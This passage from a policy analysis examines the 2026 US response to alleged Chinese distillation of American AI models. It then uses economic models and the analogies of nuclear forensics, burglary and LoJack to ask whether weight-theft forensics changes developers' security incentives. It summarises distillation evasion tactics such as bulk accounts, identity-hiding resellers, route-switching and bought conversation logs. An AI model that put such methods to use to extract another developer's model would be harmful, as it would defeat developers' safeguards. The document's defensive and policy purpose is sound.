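The same analysis suggests aiming threats at the attackers most likely to be deterred, even if others attack more often. A company that sells to American customers and buys American chips has a lot to lose from sanctions. It also has to release its model to make money, which gives others a chance to test it. An employee with a career and a family has a lot to lose from prison. An intelligence service that keeps the weights to itself has little to fear from either penalty, so concentrating threats on such services would probably deter fewer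 thefts.

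## The 2026 campaign against distillation as a test of both approaches

China's AI companies should be easier to deter than its intelligence services, since they release their models and several depend on American chips. In 2026 American officials accused six of these companies of distilling American models, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. During the same months, American developers made distillation harder. The campaign therefore allows a rough comparison between exposing offenders and blocking them, although distillers never obtain the weights.

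### From the developers' disclosures to a House vote

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made the first accusations in February, when Anthropic reported the 24,000 fraudulent accounts. They described campaigns involving DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and others, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. At this stage, the public case against the Chinese companies came almost entirely from their American competitors, and it did not show how much any one Chinese company depended on distillation.

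In response, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 43-0 on 22 April for the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which Representative Bill Huizenga had introduced a week earlier. The next day Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, signed a memorandum, NSTM-4, in which he accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. On 24 April the State Department reportedly sent Beijing a formal message and told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

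Kratsios promised to share information with American developers, help them build defences and "explore a range of measures" against those responsible. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a paper from the American AI policy institute IAPS, pointed out that he had not specified which legal powers the government would use or how enforcement would work. It also called for linking the response to chip controls, because Chinese companies could rent American chips in third countries to train on the answers they had collected.

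The House bill is more detailed, giving the Commerce Department 180 days to identify companies that had carried out "model extraction attacks", the bill's term for distillation without permission, and those who had supplied them with fraudulent accounts. Their names would go on a public list. A committee of officials would vote on adding them to the Entity List, the American export blacklist, and the president could freeze their property. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) puts the cost at only $35 million up to 2031.

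Under the bill, the president may impose sanctions but does not have to. Just Security defends this discretion because a president who must impose sanctions cannot offer to withhold them from a company that agrees to stop. But the offer gives him leverage only over companies that believe he would otherwise impose sanctions. Baliga and colleagues' model of attribution supports the opposite approach, because in it a defender deters more attacks by committing itself in advance.

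Maldonado, in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports the bill but raises two objections about the risk of false accusations. She warns that the public list would probably rest on what AI companies disclose, without independent verification, and wants the government to publish a summary of its evidence against each company. She also objects that the bill relies heavily on breaches of terms of service, which are private contracts that differ between companies and change often.

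### A blacklist on hold

On 17 June Reuters reported that the Trump administration had held off penalising DeepSeek because it did not want to raise tensions with Beijing. A committee drawn from several government departments had already approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List, according to Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*.

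The case against DeepSeek concerned support for China's military and intelligence services. The committee also seems to have given its approval in 2025, before the developers' disclosures, so the delay was not a judgement about distillation. But any Chinese company reading the report could see that a finding against it might have no consequences. The four-step calculation in the previous section used an invented probability of 0.3 for this last step, and the real figure for DeepSeek in mid-2026 may have been lower.

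In July Moonshot released Kimi K3, which alarmed its American competitors. On 22 July Kratsios accused the company of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). He wrote that Moonshot ran a "sophisticated internal platform" for distilling American models and switched between methods of access to avoid detection. He also alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used such chips in Thailand, in breach of American export rules (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*). The chip charge is legally simpler because export controls, unlike terms of service, are law.

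The Treasury also threatened sanctions that month. On 5 August four senators, two from each party, proposed a law to support such threats. *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (2026), from Senator Bill Hagerty's office, describes an approach much like the House bill's. The government would identify and publicly expose foreign distillers, help developers detect them, and have the authority to impose export controls and financial sanctions.

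### The evidence in the September advisory

On 8 September the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI set out the US government's fullest public case against distillation by Chinese companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

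The agencies say the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. The companies also sent requests through cloud providers, through resellers whose systems hide the user's identity, and through a grey market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations". If the model's developer blocked one route, software switched to another.

In their section on DeepSeek, the agencies write that the company distilled a dozen American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Most of those American models did not exist when DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. But DeepSeek kept updating V3 and R1, so the table compares each American model with the next version of either.

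| American model on the agencies' list | Public release | Next version of R1 or V3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | V3, December 2024 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | V3, December 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3 update, March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 | R1 update, May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | R1 update, six days later |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
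| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | V3.1, about two weeks later |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |

The remaining two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", match no product name exactly. The agencies probably meant smaller versions of GPT-4o or GPT-4.1.

Later versions therefore explain how these models could have contributed to "R1 and V3", but not the dates. Nobody outside Anthropic could have distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5 by the middle of 2025, because Anthropic released it at the end of September. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 fit only if "mid-2025" includes August. Most likely, the campaign went on longer than the agencies wrote and somebody was careless with the end date.

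That would be a small mistake, but DeepSeek's lawyers would raise it if sanctions were based on this document. It also matters for the original R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous. Of the models on the list, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps a smaller related model were available in time to help train it. The agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. They may be right, but their list does not show how much distilled data went into the versions that this figure covers.

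The agencies' evidence appears to come from usage records and intelligence, with little or no use of lineage tests. Usage records could provide much of it, such as which models an account queried and whether it asked for legal writing or software. But a developer's records don't cover what happens to an answer after it leaves the developer's servers, so they cannot show that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 and data from GPT-4o to train Kimi K2, as the agencies state. For that, the agencies would need information from inside Moonshot, or they would have to infer it from the timing and the kinds of question asked.

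Some entries describe conduct that is hard to call theft. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published under a licence that lets anyone use them. MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to write and review its own software. That is the product's intended use, although Anthropic does not offer it in China. Anyone bringing a sanctions case would have to separate these entries from the fraudulent accounts.

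The agencies' broadest claim is that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' work, not a supplement to it, which they infer from the size and sophistication of the campaigns. Size alone is poor evidence, because companies train large models on trillions of tokens and the agencies count only billions in the campaigns. The claim could still be true, because a small amount of worked reasoning from a stronger model can greatly improve a weaker one. The delays that Reuters reported in November are better evidence than the token counts, since losing access to American models' answers would hardly slow a company that did not need them.

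The agencies' three main recommendations are all for developers. The agencies want them to look for suspicious patterns, such as new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance, and to share what they find with one another and with cloud companies. They also want developers to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. A distiller that cannot tell good answers from altered ones has to check them all or risk training on bad data, though the agencies believe that the Chinese companies already have systems for spotting them. A customer whom the developer wrongly suspects would get worse answers and might never find out why.

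### Replies from Beijing and the companies

China responded mainly by warning of retaliation. On 27 July, the state-run China Daily ran the headline *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026). According to Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), China warned in September of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

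If the June report was accurate, such warnings can work. American officials had reportedly delayed the Entity List decision to avoid friction with Beijing, so the threat of retaliation was holding back the United States in its own effort to deter distillation.

The accused companies have said less. Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment in July, and neither Moonshot nor Z.AI immediately answered Reuters in November. Their lack of response is weak evidence of guilt, because a company that may face sanctions has good legal reasons to keep quiet even if it is innocent.

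American developers' own conduct complicates the argument. News organisations and artists are suing several of them for training models on their work without permission or payment (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). The fake accounts used for distillation distinguish the two cases, but a foreign government that doubts American motives may not find that difference decisive.

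### Penalties by December

No American penalty against any of the six companies for distillation had come to light by early December 2026, ten months after the first disclosures and three months after the advisory. Neither bill appears to have become law. After the committee vote, the House bill still had to pass both chambers, possibly as part of the annual defence bill. For the Senate bill, the record in U.S. Congress' *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026) shows only its referral to the Senate Banking Committee on the day senators introduced it.

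In October two House members proposed a milder law, the AI Cyber Defense Act. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation attacks from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The institute would first have to define such an attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing among developers of open models. One sponsor, Representative Pat Harrigan, worries that China has chosen to stay six to twelve months behind and distil American models for 5 to 10 per cent of what they cost to develop. If he is right, distilling is so valuable to China that a modest penalty would not deter it.

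Washington did penalise some Chinese AI companies that month, for something closer to weight theft than distillation is. On 19 October the State Department sanctioned five companies connected to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a jury had convicted in January of stealing AI trade secrets. ChinaTechNews' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex* (2026) reports that the five included Ding's start-up, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and MiraclePlus, a start-up programme that had bought a share in it. The department acted under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which officials had first used in February against the Russian broker of stolen hacking tools. According to Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026), the government blocked the property of one MiraclePlus fund, banned nearly all transactions with it and restricted lending by American banks. China's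 commerce ministry expressed "firm opposition" and promised unspecified "necessary measures".

So the government will act against Chinese companies when it has a named thief, a conviction and a law that plainly covers the offence. The sanctions came more than two years after Ding's indictment in 2024. The judge later dismissed the economic espionage charges and sentenced Ding to 12 months in prison, and the Justice Department is appealing. The sanctioned companies were also far smaller than Alibaba, so punishing them carried less diplomatic risk.

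In November the Commerce Department also added seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the Entity List over the risk that they would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). These listings were not for distillation, and none of the seven is among the six in the advisory. One of them, Speedmatrix, had reportedly operated Nvidia chips in Malaysia on Alibaba's behalf, so its listing may affect Alibaba.

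Meanwhile the distillation appears to have continued. Moonshot was among the companies in the February disclosures, and the State Department reportedly warned other governments about it in April. Kimi K3, which the agencies say drew on a lot of Fable data, came out in July. In September Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot, and in November a source told Reuters that the company was distilling two more American developers' models. Moonshot might have distilled even more if nobody had exposed it. But if officials accuse a company several times in a year and never penalise it, the company has good reason to think that *a*, the chance of being correctly named and punished, is low.

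The theory predicts this when exposure carries no penalty, so it is not evidence against punishment. Nobody has sanctioned one of these companies for distillation to see whether that deters the others.

### Two late models and two possible causes

On 26 November Reuters reported that safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed Chinese AI development. Its account, published in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), relies on anonymous sources. Two of them said Z.AI had planned to release its next main model, GLM-5.5, in November but had not done so. One said better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason.

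A source quoted in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) said Moonshot's work had slowed too. As OpenAI's and Anthropic's models became harder to distil, the company switched to Google's and Meta's, whose latest releases were attractive substitutes.

A new American chip rule took effect a week before these reports, so its effects are easy to confuse with those of the campaign against distillation. The rule requires a licence to send advanced American chips to a foreign data centre that rents large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) puts the threshold at the capacity of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 330 of its newer B200s, far below what frontier training needs. According to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026),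 the rule also requires licences for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and sellers with pending deals have 90 days to obtain them.

The dates help separate the effect of the safeguards from that of the chip rule. The rule took effect on 19 November, with some requirements not applying until February, so it can hardly explain why a model due in November was already late. Z.AI had hoped to finish training and release GLM-5.5 by the end of the year, but the source expected the chip rule to delay this until the first quarter of 2027 or later. When Reuters published its story, the delay that safeguards helped to cause was therefore roughly a month, and the longer delay expected from the chip rule was still a forecast.

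Even the first month has other possible causes. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model behind Z.AI's stopgap release, GLM-5.4, and projects of that size often run late. Older export controls already limited the company's chip supply. The source said "partly", and nobody has published an estimate of the share. An insider may also prefer to blame American restrictions for a delay that began with the company's own engineering.

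The figures for Moonshot concern only chips, and the effect of the safeguards on the company is unknown. Moonshot releases a major model about every six months. Sources expect that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, which would put the release of Kimi K4 in mid-2027. Foreign Nvidia chips were reportedly decisive for Kimi K3. Z.AI is less exposed because it has partly switched on its own data centre, which uses Chinese chips.

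The chip rule is a poor punishment for distillation because it applies to Chinese companies whether or not they distil. In Baliga and colleagues' terms, distilling adds nothing to the risk of punishment. The rule could still reduce the benefits of distilling, because a model's answers are of little use to a company without the chips to train on them.

The safeguards seem to have achieved something that months of accusations did not, but they worked more as defence than as deterrence. Developers detected suspicious accounts and either closed them or gave them less useful answers. Moonshot switched to distilling other models, which suggests that protecting two companies' models moves part of the problem to other developers. Better cooperation might help, for example if Anthropic could quickly tell Google which networks of accounts it had just shut down. But Bloomberg reported in April that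 developers shared little of this information because they were unsure what competition law allowed.

Distillers may also find routes that no account check will catch. Martindale notes that a company can buy records of other people's conversations with a model. The developer would see only the original customers, so its safeguards would have nothing unusual to detect.

### From blocked accounts to stolen files

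Blocking half of a distiller's requests does some good, and the developer can improve its filters the following week. But a weight thief needs only one copy, so a safeguard that starts working the day after the theft achieves nothing. The reported success against Z.AI is therefore weak evidence that raising a developer from SL3 (RAND's grade for stopping criminals) to SL4 (its grade for stopping routine state operations) would slow weight thieves down.

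The campaign may make deterrence by detection look weaker than it would be for weights, because weight theft is easier to punish. Breaking into a company and stealing its weights is a crime under existing law. The legal status of distillation is much less clear, so IAPS wants Congress to state explicitly that it counts as trade secret theft. The October sanctions suggest that officials act more readily when the offence is familiar. But the reported reason for sparing DeepSeek was the relationship with Beijing, and that reason would apply just as much if DeepSeek had stolen weights.

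In distillation cases, developers have millions of logged requests that may help them identify the company behind the accounts, but tests on the finished model provide only weak evidence. After a weight theft, a test of whether a suspect model derives from the stolen weights might be conclusive, but the logs might contain only a single transfer under a stolen password.

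## Whether better forensics weakens or strengthens the incentive to prevent theft

A conclusive test for stolen weights would affect developers as well as thieves. If fewer thieves tried, a developer might decide it needed less security. But the test would also reveal whose weights had been stolen, and a company that expects public blame for a theft has more reason to prevent one. Both effects can happen at once, so the net effect on the incentive to prevent theft depends on which is larger.

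### How fewer attempts can lead to weaker security

A developer that cares only about its own costs will buy a security measure if it expects the measure to prevent more loss than it costs. In symbols, the developer buys it if

*q*(*p*₀ − *p*₁)*L* > *k*

where *q* is the chance that someone attempts a theft while the measure is in use, *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the chances that the attempt succeeds without and with the measure, *L* is the developer's loss from a theft, and *k* is the cost of the measure.

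According to one argument, better forensics weakens prevention because thieves who expect punishment make fewer attempts. A given security measure then prevents fewer thefts for the same price. If the expected saving drops below that price, the developer stops paying for the measure, and the thieves who still try succeed more often.

Cook and MacDonald (2011) make a similar argument about cars in *The Role of Private Action in Controlling Crime*. A driver who parks in a dark alley instead of a secure garage knows that insurance will cover much of the loss if the car is stolen, and that the police will probably find it at no charge. Cook and MacDonald therefore expect more cars in alleys than would be best for society. Economists call it moral hazard when people take less care because someone else bears part of the cost.

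For developers, the argument applies only to measures that were barely worth buying. A measure that costs $30 million and prevents $500 million of expected loss is still worth buying if attempts halve. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that a theft could imperil a developer's business. A developer is therefore unlikely to give up access logs or guarded data centres because forensics has improved.

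The expensive measures at SL4 and SL5, which developers have mostly not bought yet, are most at risk. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that SL5 could take five years of research and development, and argues that companies have poor incentives to pursue it because of the investment required. Better forensics might give developers one more reason to put off these measures.

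### A worked example

Suppose a measure costs $30 million and cuts a thief's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.2. A theft would cost the developer $200 million, and there is a 0.8 chance that someone will attempt one. The measure saves an expected 0.8 × 0.3 × $200 million = $48 million, so the developer buys it. The chance of a successful theft is then 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

If forensics halves the chance of an attempt, the measure saves only $24 million, so the developer doesn't buy it. The chance of a theft then rises to 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, even though attempts are half as likely. If forensics also lets outsiders trace the leak to the developer, and the resulting blame raises the developer's loss to $300 million, the measure saves $36 million. That again makes the measure worth buying, and the chance of a theft falls to 0.08.

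| | Chance of an attempt | Developer's loss from a theft | Saving from the measure | Does the developer buy it? | Chance of a theft | Developer's total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No forensics | 0.8 | $200m | $48m | Yes | 0.16 | $62m |
| Forensics deters thieves | 0.4 | $200m | $24m | No | 0.20 | $40m |
| Forensics deters thieves and exposes the developer | 0.4 | $300m | $36m | Yes | 0.08 | $54m |

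The last column adds the expected loss from theft to the price of the measure. A developer would most like forensics that deters thieves without exposing the developer's own failures, even though theft is more likely in that case than in any other. It might therefore support research on lineage tests while opposing any rule that let outsiders run them on its models. It would still be better off with forensics that exposed its failures than with no forensics.

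Whether thefts rise in this example depends on the share of attempts that forensics prevents. The developer drops the measure once the chance of an attempt falls below 0.5. Without the measure, theft is more likely than it was originally only if the chance of an attempt is still above 0.32. Forensics therefore increases theft if it prevents between 37.5 and 60 per cent of attempts. Below that range, the developer keeps the measure, and above it, so few attempts remain that theft becomes rarer even without the measure.

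The example also treats security as a single purchase, but a developer can often adjust its spending gradually. Suppose that every extra $10 million halves a thief's chance of success. The developer will keep spending until another dollar would reduce its expected loss by less than a dollar, which happens when that loss has fallen to about $14 million. If a theft would cost it $200 million, that is a 7 per cent chance of theft, however many attempts it expects. If forensics halves the attempts, the developer can spend $10 million less and still face a 7 per cent chance, so deterrence saves it money without making theft rarer. If exposure raises the loss to $300 million, the developer spends more and the chance of theft falls to about 5 per cent.

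Extra security spending probably has diminishing returns, so some of the benefit of deterrence would remain. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models the cost of AI errors with a formula that the economists Gordon and Loeb used in 2002 for security breaches. In the simplest version, risk is roughly inversely proportional to spending. If that described weight theft, halving the attempts would reduce thefts by about 29 per cent, even after the developer cut its spending in response. Security that comes in large steps, such as a new isolated data centre, is more like the $30 million measure, so protection could drop suddenly.

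### How a traceable leak exposes its owner

The opposite argument is that better forensics raises *L*. A developer whose weights leak today may keep the leak quiet or never learn of it. If a lineage test later connects a criminal's model to that developer, customers may ask whether their data is safe, regulators may investigate the company's security, and people harmed by the model may sue. The developer then has more to lose from a theft, so more security measures are worth paying for.

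This argument holds only if someone other than the developer learns the test result. If only the developer can compare suspect models with its secret weights, it could recognise its own stolen model, say nothing and avoid the blame. Better tests would then help it investigate the theft without raising *L*. An independent laboratory that held fingerprints of every frontier developer's models could recognise the stolen model without the developer's permission.

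Exposure also has to add enough to the developer's loss to change its decision. In the example, the measure is worth buying only if a theft costs more than $250 million, so the damage to the developer's reputation had to add $50 million. Investigators also cannot trace a stolen model that never surfaces. The developer might still pay for protection against thieves who would release or sell its model, but exposure would give it little reason to pay for measures that only stop spies.

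### The same argument about uranium and plutonium

Nuclear security specialists have debated this question for about 20 years. Nuclear forensics uses the composition of uranium or plutonium, including trace contaminants, to work out where it came from. Its main purpose is to identify who supplied the material for a terrorist bomb, but its supporters also expect it to make countries guard their stocks more carefully. The U.S. Congress stated in the *Nuclear Forensics and Attribution Act* (2010) that the threat of effective attribution "could compel improved security at material storage facilities".

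Decker (2011), in *Before the First Bomb Goes Off*, calls it the "basic hypothesis" that countries will reduce their stocks of nuclear material and protect them better if others can hold them accountable for what happens to the material. Her 2006 Foreign Policy article, *Who Pays When the Bomb Goes Off?*, proposed making countries pay damages and argued that incentives to prevent theft are weak without such accountability. *Deterrence of Nuclear Terror* (2011) goes further and recommends retaliating against a state that failed to secure its material, because the terrorists may be out of reach.

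Tracing can also reveal leaks before anyone has used the material. The Arms Control Association's *Before the Day After* proposes testing uranium and plutonium that police seize from smugglers and putting the facilities it came from on a watch list. This would help because countries don't always notice or report their losses. According to Decker's 2006 article, the International Atomic Energy Agency could find no recorded theft matching 80 per cent of seizures. A missing container of uranium at least leaves a gap in an inventory, whereas a lineage match might be the first sign that weights had been stolen.

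*Deterring State Sponsorship of Nuclear Terrorism* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2008) opposes threats to punish countries for lax security. Russia and Pakistan already had strong reasons to fear nuclear terrorism, because terrorists might attack Moscow or Islamabad. An American threat would add little to that fear and could do considerable harm. A government that discovered a theft would be reluctant to warn anyone, since a warning would identify it as the source. It would also hesitate to let foreign experts into its facilities or provide samples for a forensic database. The report recommends promising not to punish countries that disclose thefts, and encouraging better security in other ways, such as making sales of sensitive technology conditional on it.

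The objection about secrecy applies to developers. A company that expects blame for a leak has reason not to look for one, and not to give a laboratory the fingerprint that would identify its model. In his foreword to Decker's 2011 paper, Graham Allison of Harvard suggests treating countries as less culpable if they met a "gold standard" of security and were open about it. The same exchange could work for developers, with a lighter penalty for a company that had submitted a fingerprint and passed a security inspection but whose weights were stolen anyway.

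The objection that threats add little to the incentive to prevent theft is weaker for developers than for governments. A nuclear attack could destroy a country's capital, so its government already has an enormous stake in preventing nuclear theft. If criminals use a stolen model to break into hospitals, its developer loses sales and reputation, but the hospitals and their patients suffer most of the harm. Accountability can therefore add more to the developer's incentive.

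Penalties against developers are also more credible. The United States was never likely to attack Russia over a poorly guarded warehouse, but it can fine an American company or let a court award damages. The court can also order the company to hand over its records, which helps establish whether it was careless and whether managers knew about the theft. The council's report rejected penalties for failing to report a leak, on the grounds that it would be extremely difficult to find out whether Pakistani officials had known of one in advance.

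None of these works shows that forensics has made a country improve its security. Congress wrote only that it "could", and Decker called the idea a "hypothesis". *Nuclear Attribution as Deterrence*, a paper from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, found the technology well developed but not foolproof and concluded that it provided little deterrent value at the time. It suggested publicising existing capabilities more. The nuclear literature is useful mainly for analysing what accountability might do, including how it could discourage cooperation.

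### What one victim's precautions do to the others

So far the developer has been the only target, but a thief who finds one company well protected may try another. Shavell (1991), in *Individual Precautions to Prevent Theft*, analyses this with a model of households and burglars. A household chooses how much to spend on precautions, *x*. If a burglar enters, the household loses *s*(*x*), which falls as *x* rises. With a probability *p* of burglary, the household tries to minimise

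*p* · *s*(*x*) + *x*

How much a household spends on a precaution depends on whether burglars can see it before they choose a house. A safe is hidden, so it limits what a burglar takes but doesn't affect which house he enters. The household therefore treats *p*, the chance of a burglary, as fixed and stops spending on the safe when another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of loss. Bars on the windows are visible and may send the burglar next door. Shavell calls this the diversion effect, and it leads households to spend more on visible precautions than on hidden ones.

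If all the households decided together, they would gain nothing from diversion, because every neighbour would have bars too. They would instead count a benefit that a single household ignores, which is that burglars put less effort into burglary when every house yields less. Shavell calls this the deterrence effect.

| Who decides | Benefits they count |
|---|---|
| One household, hidden precaution | Burglars take less from it |
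| One household, visible precaution | Burglars take less from it, and some go elsewhere |
| All households together | Burglars take less from each house, and there are fewer burglaries |
| Society as a whole, in Shavell's model | There are fewer burglaries, so burglars waste less effort |

Households acting alone therefore buy fewer hidden precautions than would be best for them as a group. They may buy too many or too few visible ones, depending on whether those precautions divert more theft to other households than they deter overall.

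A published and verified security level can divert thieves to other targets, as bars on the windows do. Leading developers' models are often only months apart, so a government that wants a frontier model may settle for whichever is easiest to steal. One company's move to SL4 might then mostly increase the danger to its rivals. The company would still benefit from a lower chance of an attempt on its own model, which the worked example left out. If the $30 million measure were visible and also cut that chance from 0.4 to 0.2, it would save $32 million instead of $24 million, and the developer would buy it without any added accountability.

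Shavell assumes there are so many households that no single one can affect burglars' overall effort. Frontier developers are few, so one with the only model worth taking could noticeably reduce the return on stealing weights. A developer well ahead of its rivals should therefore take more account of general deterrence than Shavell's households do.

Shavell's treatment of society's interests fits weights less well. He doesn't count the stolen goods as a loss to society, because the burglar gains what the household loses, so in his view victims as a group want more protection than is good for society. But a thief who copies weights may remove the model's safeguards and use it to harm third parties. Preventing the theft then benefits society, and the level of security that is best for society may be higher than developers as a group would choose to buy.

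In the worked example, forensics without exposure saved the developer $22 million but raised the chance of theft by 4 percentage points. If each theft did more than $550 million of harm to other people, the extra expected harm would exceed the developer's saving. The theft of a model that could help criminals attack hospitals or power grids might easily do that much harm.

### A hidden tracker in a few cars

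Good evidence on how detection affects theft comes from LoJack, a small radio transmitter hidden in a car. If a thief takes the car, the police switch the transmitter on remotely and follow its signal. Cars with LoJack have no warning sticker, so thieves can't tell which cars have it.

LoJack started in Massachusetts in 1986, reached South Florida in 1988 and had spread to 12 markets by the end of 1994. Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, used this gradual expansion to study LoJack's effect on theft. They found a sharp fall in car theft in central cities and a smaller one in the rest of the state. Other crimes hardly changed, so a general decline in crime is an unlikely explanation.

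NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary of the study, reports that every three LoJacks installed in central cities prevented one car theft a year. Car theft in Boston had fallen by half since LoJack arrived, though other causes may have contributed. The police recovered 95 per cent of stolen cars with LoJack, and roughly 60 per cent of stolen cars overall. They were also three times as likely to make an arrest when the stolen car had LoJack. In Los Angeles, the signals led them to 53 "chop shops", where criminals dismantle stolen cars to sell the parts.

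A few LoJack devices had a large effect because professional thieves steal so many cars. If 2 per cent of cars have the device, a thief who takes 100 cars at random has an 87 per cent chance of taking at least one that has it. At 3 per cent, the chance is 95 per cent. The thief can't avoid the risk by choosing carefully, so drivers who never bought the device benefit too.

Buyers of LoJack, a hidden car tracker, received less than 10 per cent of its total benefit. In high-crime areas, an additional LoJack was worth up to 15 times what it cost society. Ayres and Levitt therefore concluded that drivers would buy far too few. Developers may likewise spend too little on forensics that deters theft across the industry, which is one argument for sharing the cost.

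The benefit to other owners disappeared when thieves could tell which cars had the device. In Mexico, LoJack was sold only through Ford, which installed it in certain new models in some states and advertised which ones. *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2008) found that thefts of those models fell by about 55 per cent. But most of the prevented thefts shifted to unprotected cars in neighbouring states, especially cars of the same models.

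Weight thieves are in a similar position to the thieves in Mexico, because they know whose model they are stealing. If only one developer had a reputation for tracing its weights, thieves could turn to its competitors. But a lineage test that compares weights doesn't require a special device, since fine-tuned copies tend to keep traces of their parent. Developers differ in whether anyone looks for those traces. If a laboratory tested suspicious models against every frontier developer's fingerprints, thieves would have no obviously untraceable target, and the situation would be closer to the one in Boston.

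LoJack also provides some indirect evidence on whether detection makes victims careless. Ayres and Levitt measured thefts, not how often drivers locked their cars, but thefts fell sharply, so any carelessness was too small to cancel the effect. This is only mildly reassuring for developers. So few cars had LoJack that most drivers probably never thought about it, whereas a developer's security team would follow advances in forensics closely.

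Car locks also improved in the following years. Cook and MacDonald report that the share of new American cars with an electronic immobiliser, which stops the engine from starting without the right key, rose from under 5 per cent in 1989 to 86 per cent. Britain, Canada and Australia required immobilisers. Better detection evidently doesn't have to crowd out prevention, though manufacturers and governments, rather than drivers, made many of these decisions.

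### A recovered car and a copied file

A driver who buys LoJack mainly wants the car back. The average loss from a theft was about $1,000 with the device and $4,000 without it. Weights forensics can't give a developer a comparable benefit, because a thief can keep another copy after one is found. Developers therefore have even less private reason to pay for forensics than drivers had to buy LoJack.

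For the same reason, forensics should do less to make developers careless. LoJack reduces both the chance of theft and the loss from one. For an uninsured driver, the smaller loss alone removes three-quarters of the financial reason to lock the car. Forensics can reduce *q* for a developer, but it leaves *L* unchanged, or raises it if the leak becomes public. The moral hazard that Cook and MacDonald describe comes largely from getting the car back or receiving an insurance payment. A developer would face a similar moral hazard only if an insurer or the government agreed to compensate it for stolen weights.

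Forensics also deters weight theft less than car theft. If each theft carries a 2 per cent chance of arrest, someone who steals 100 cars will probably be caught, but that risk would barely worry a spy who may need to steal weights only once. Police can also search a chop shop in Los Angeles, but they may be unable to reach a foreign data centre. If forensics prevents few attempts by states, it gives developers little reason to relax their defences against states.

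### What nobody has measured at AI companies

The substitution argument assumes that developers know roughly how many people are trying to steal their weights. Developers see the attempts they detect, but the best attackers avoid detection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers lack access to the classified threat intelligence that governments have. A developer that can't tell whether the chance of a state attempt is 0.8 or 0.4 can't respond precisely when forensics halves it. It might ignore the change, or it might overestimate how well forensics works and cut prevention too much.

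The argument also assumes that developers decide how much security to buy by comparing expected costs. They may instead buy it because a large customer demands it or because they have promised to reach a certain level. According to the international report, some developers have committed to protecting their weights against criminal groups and insiders, while others have made no public commitment. Companies with similar models make different choices, which suggests that security doesn't depend only on the number of attempts. A public promise might keep a developer from lowering its defences if attempts fell, because critics could point out that it had broken its word.

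The accountability argument depends on whether customers would care about theft. Tsoy's model gives some reason to doubt that they would. In the model, a developer sells access to its AI to competing companies, which suffer the consequences of its errors. The developer benefits from making the AI safer only because it can charge these companies more, and it doesn't receive the full value of the improvement, so it may invest too little in safety. Tsoy considers ordinary errors, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice, and excludes catastrophic risks. But customers may have even less reason to pay for protecting weights, because the travel agency's chatbot would work just as well if a foreign government copied the AI behind it.

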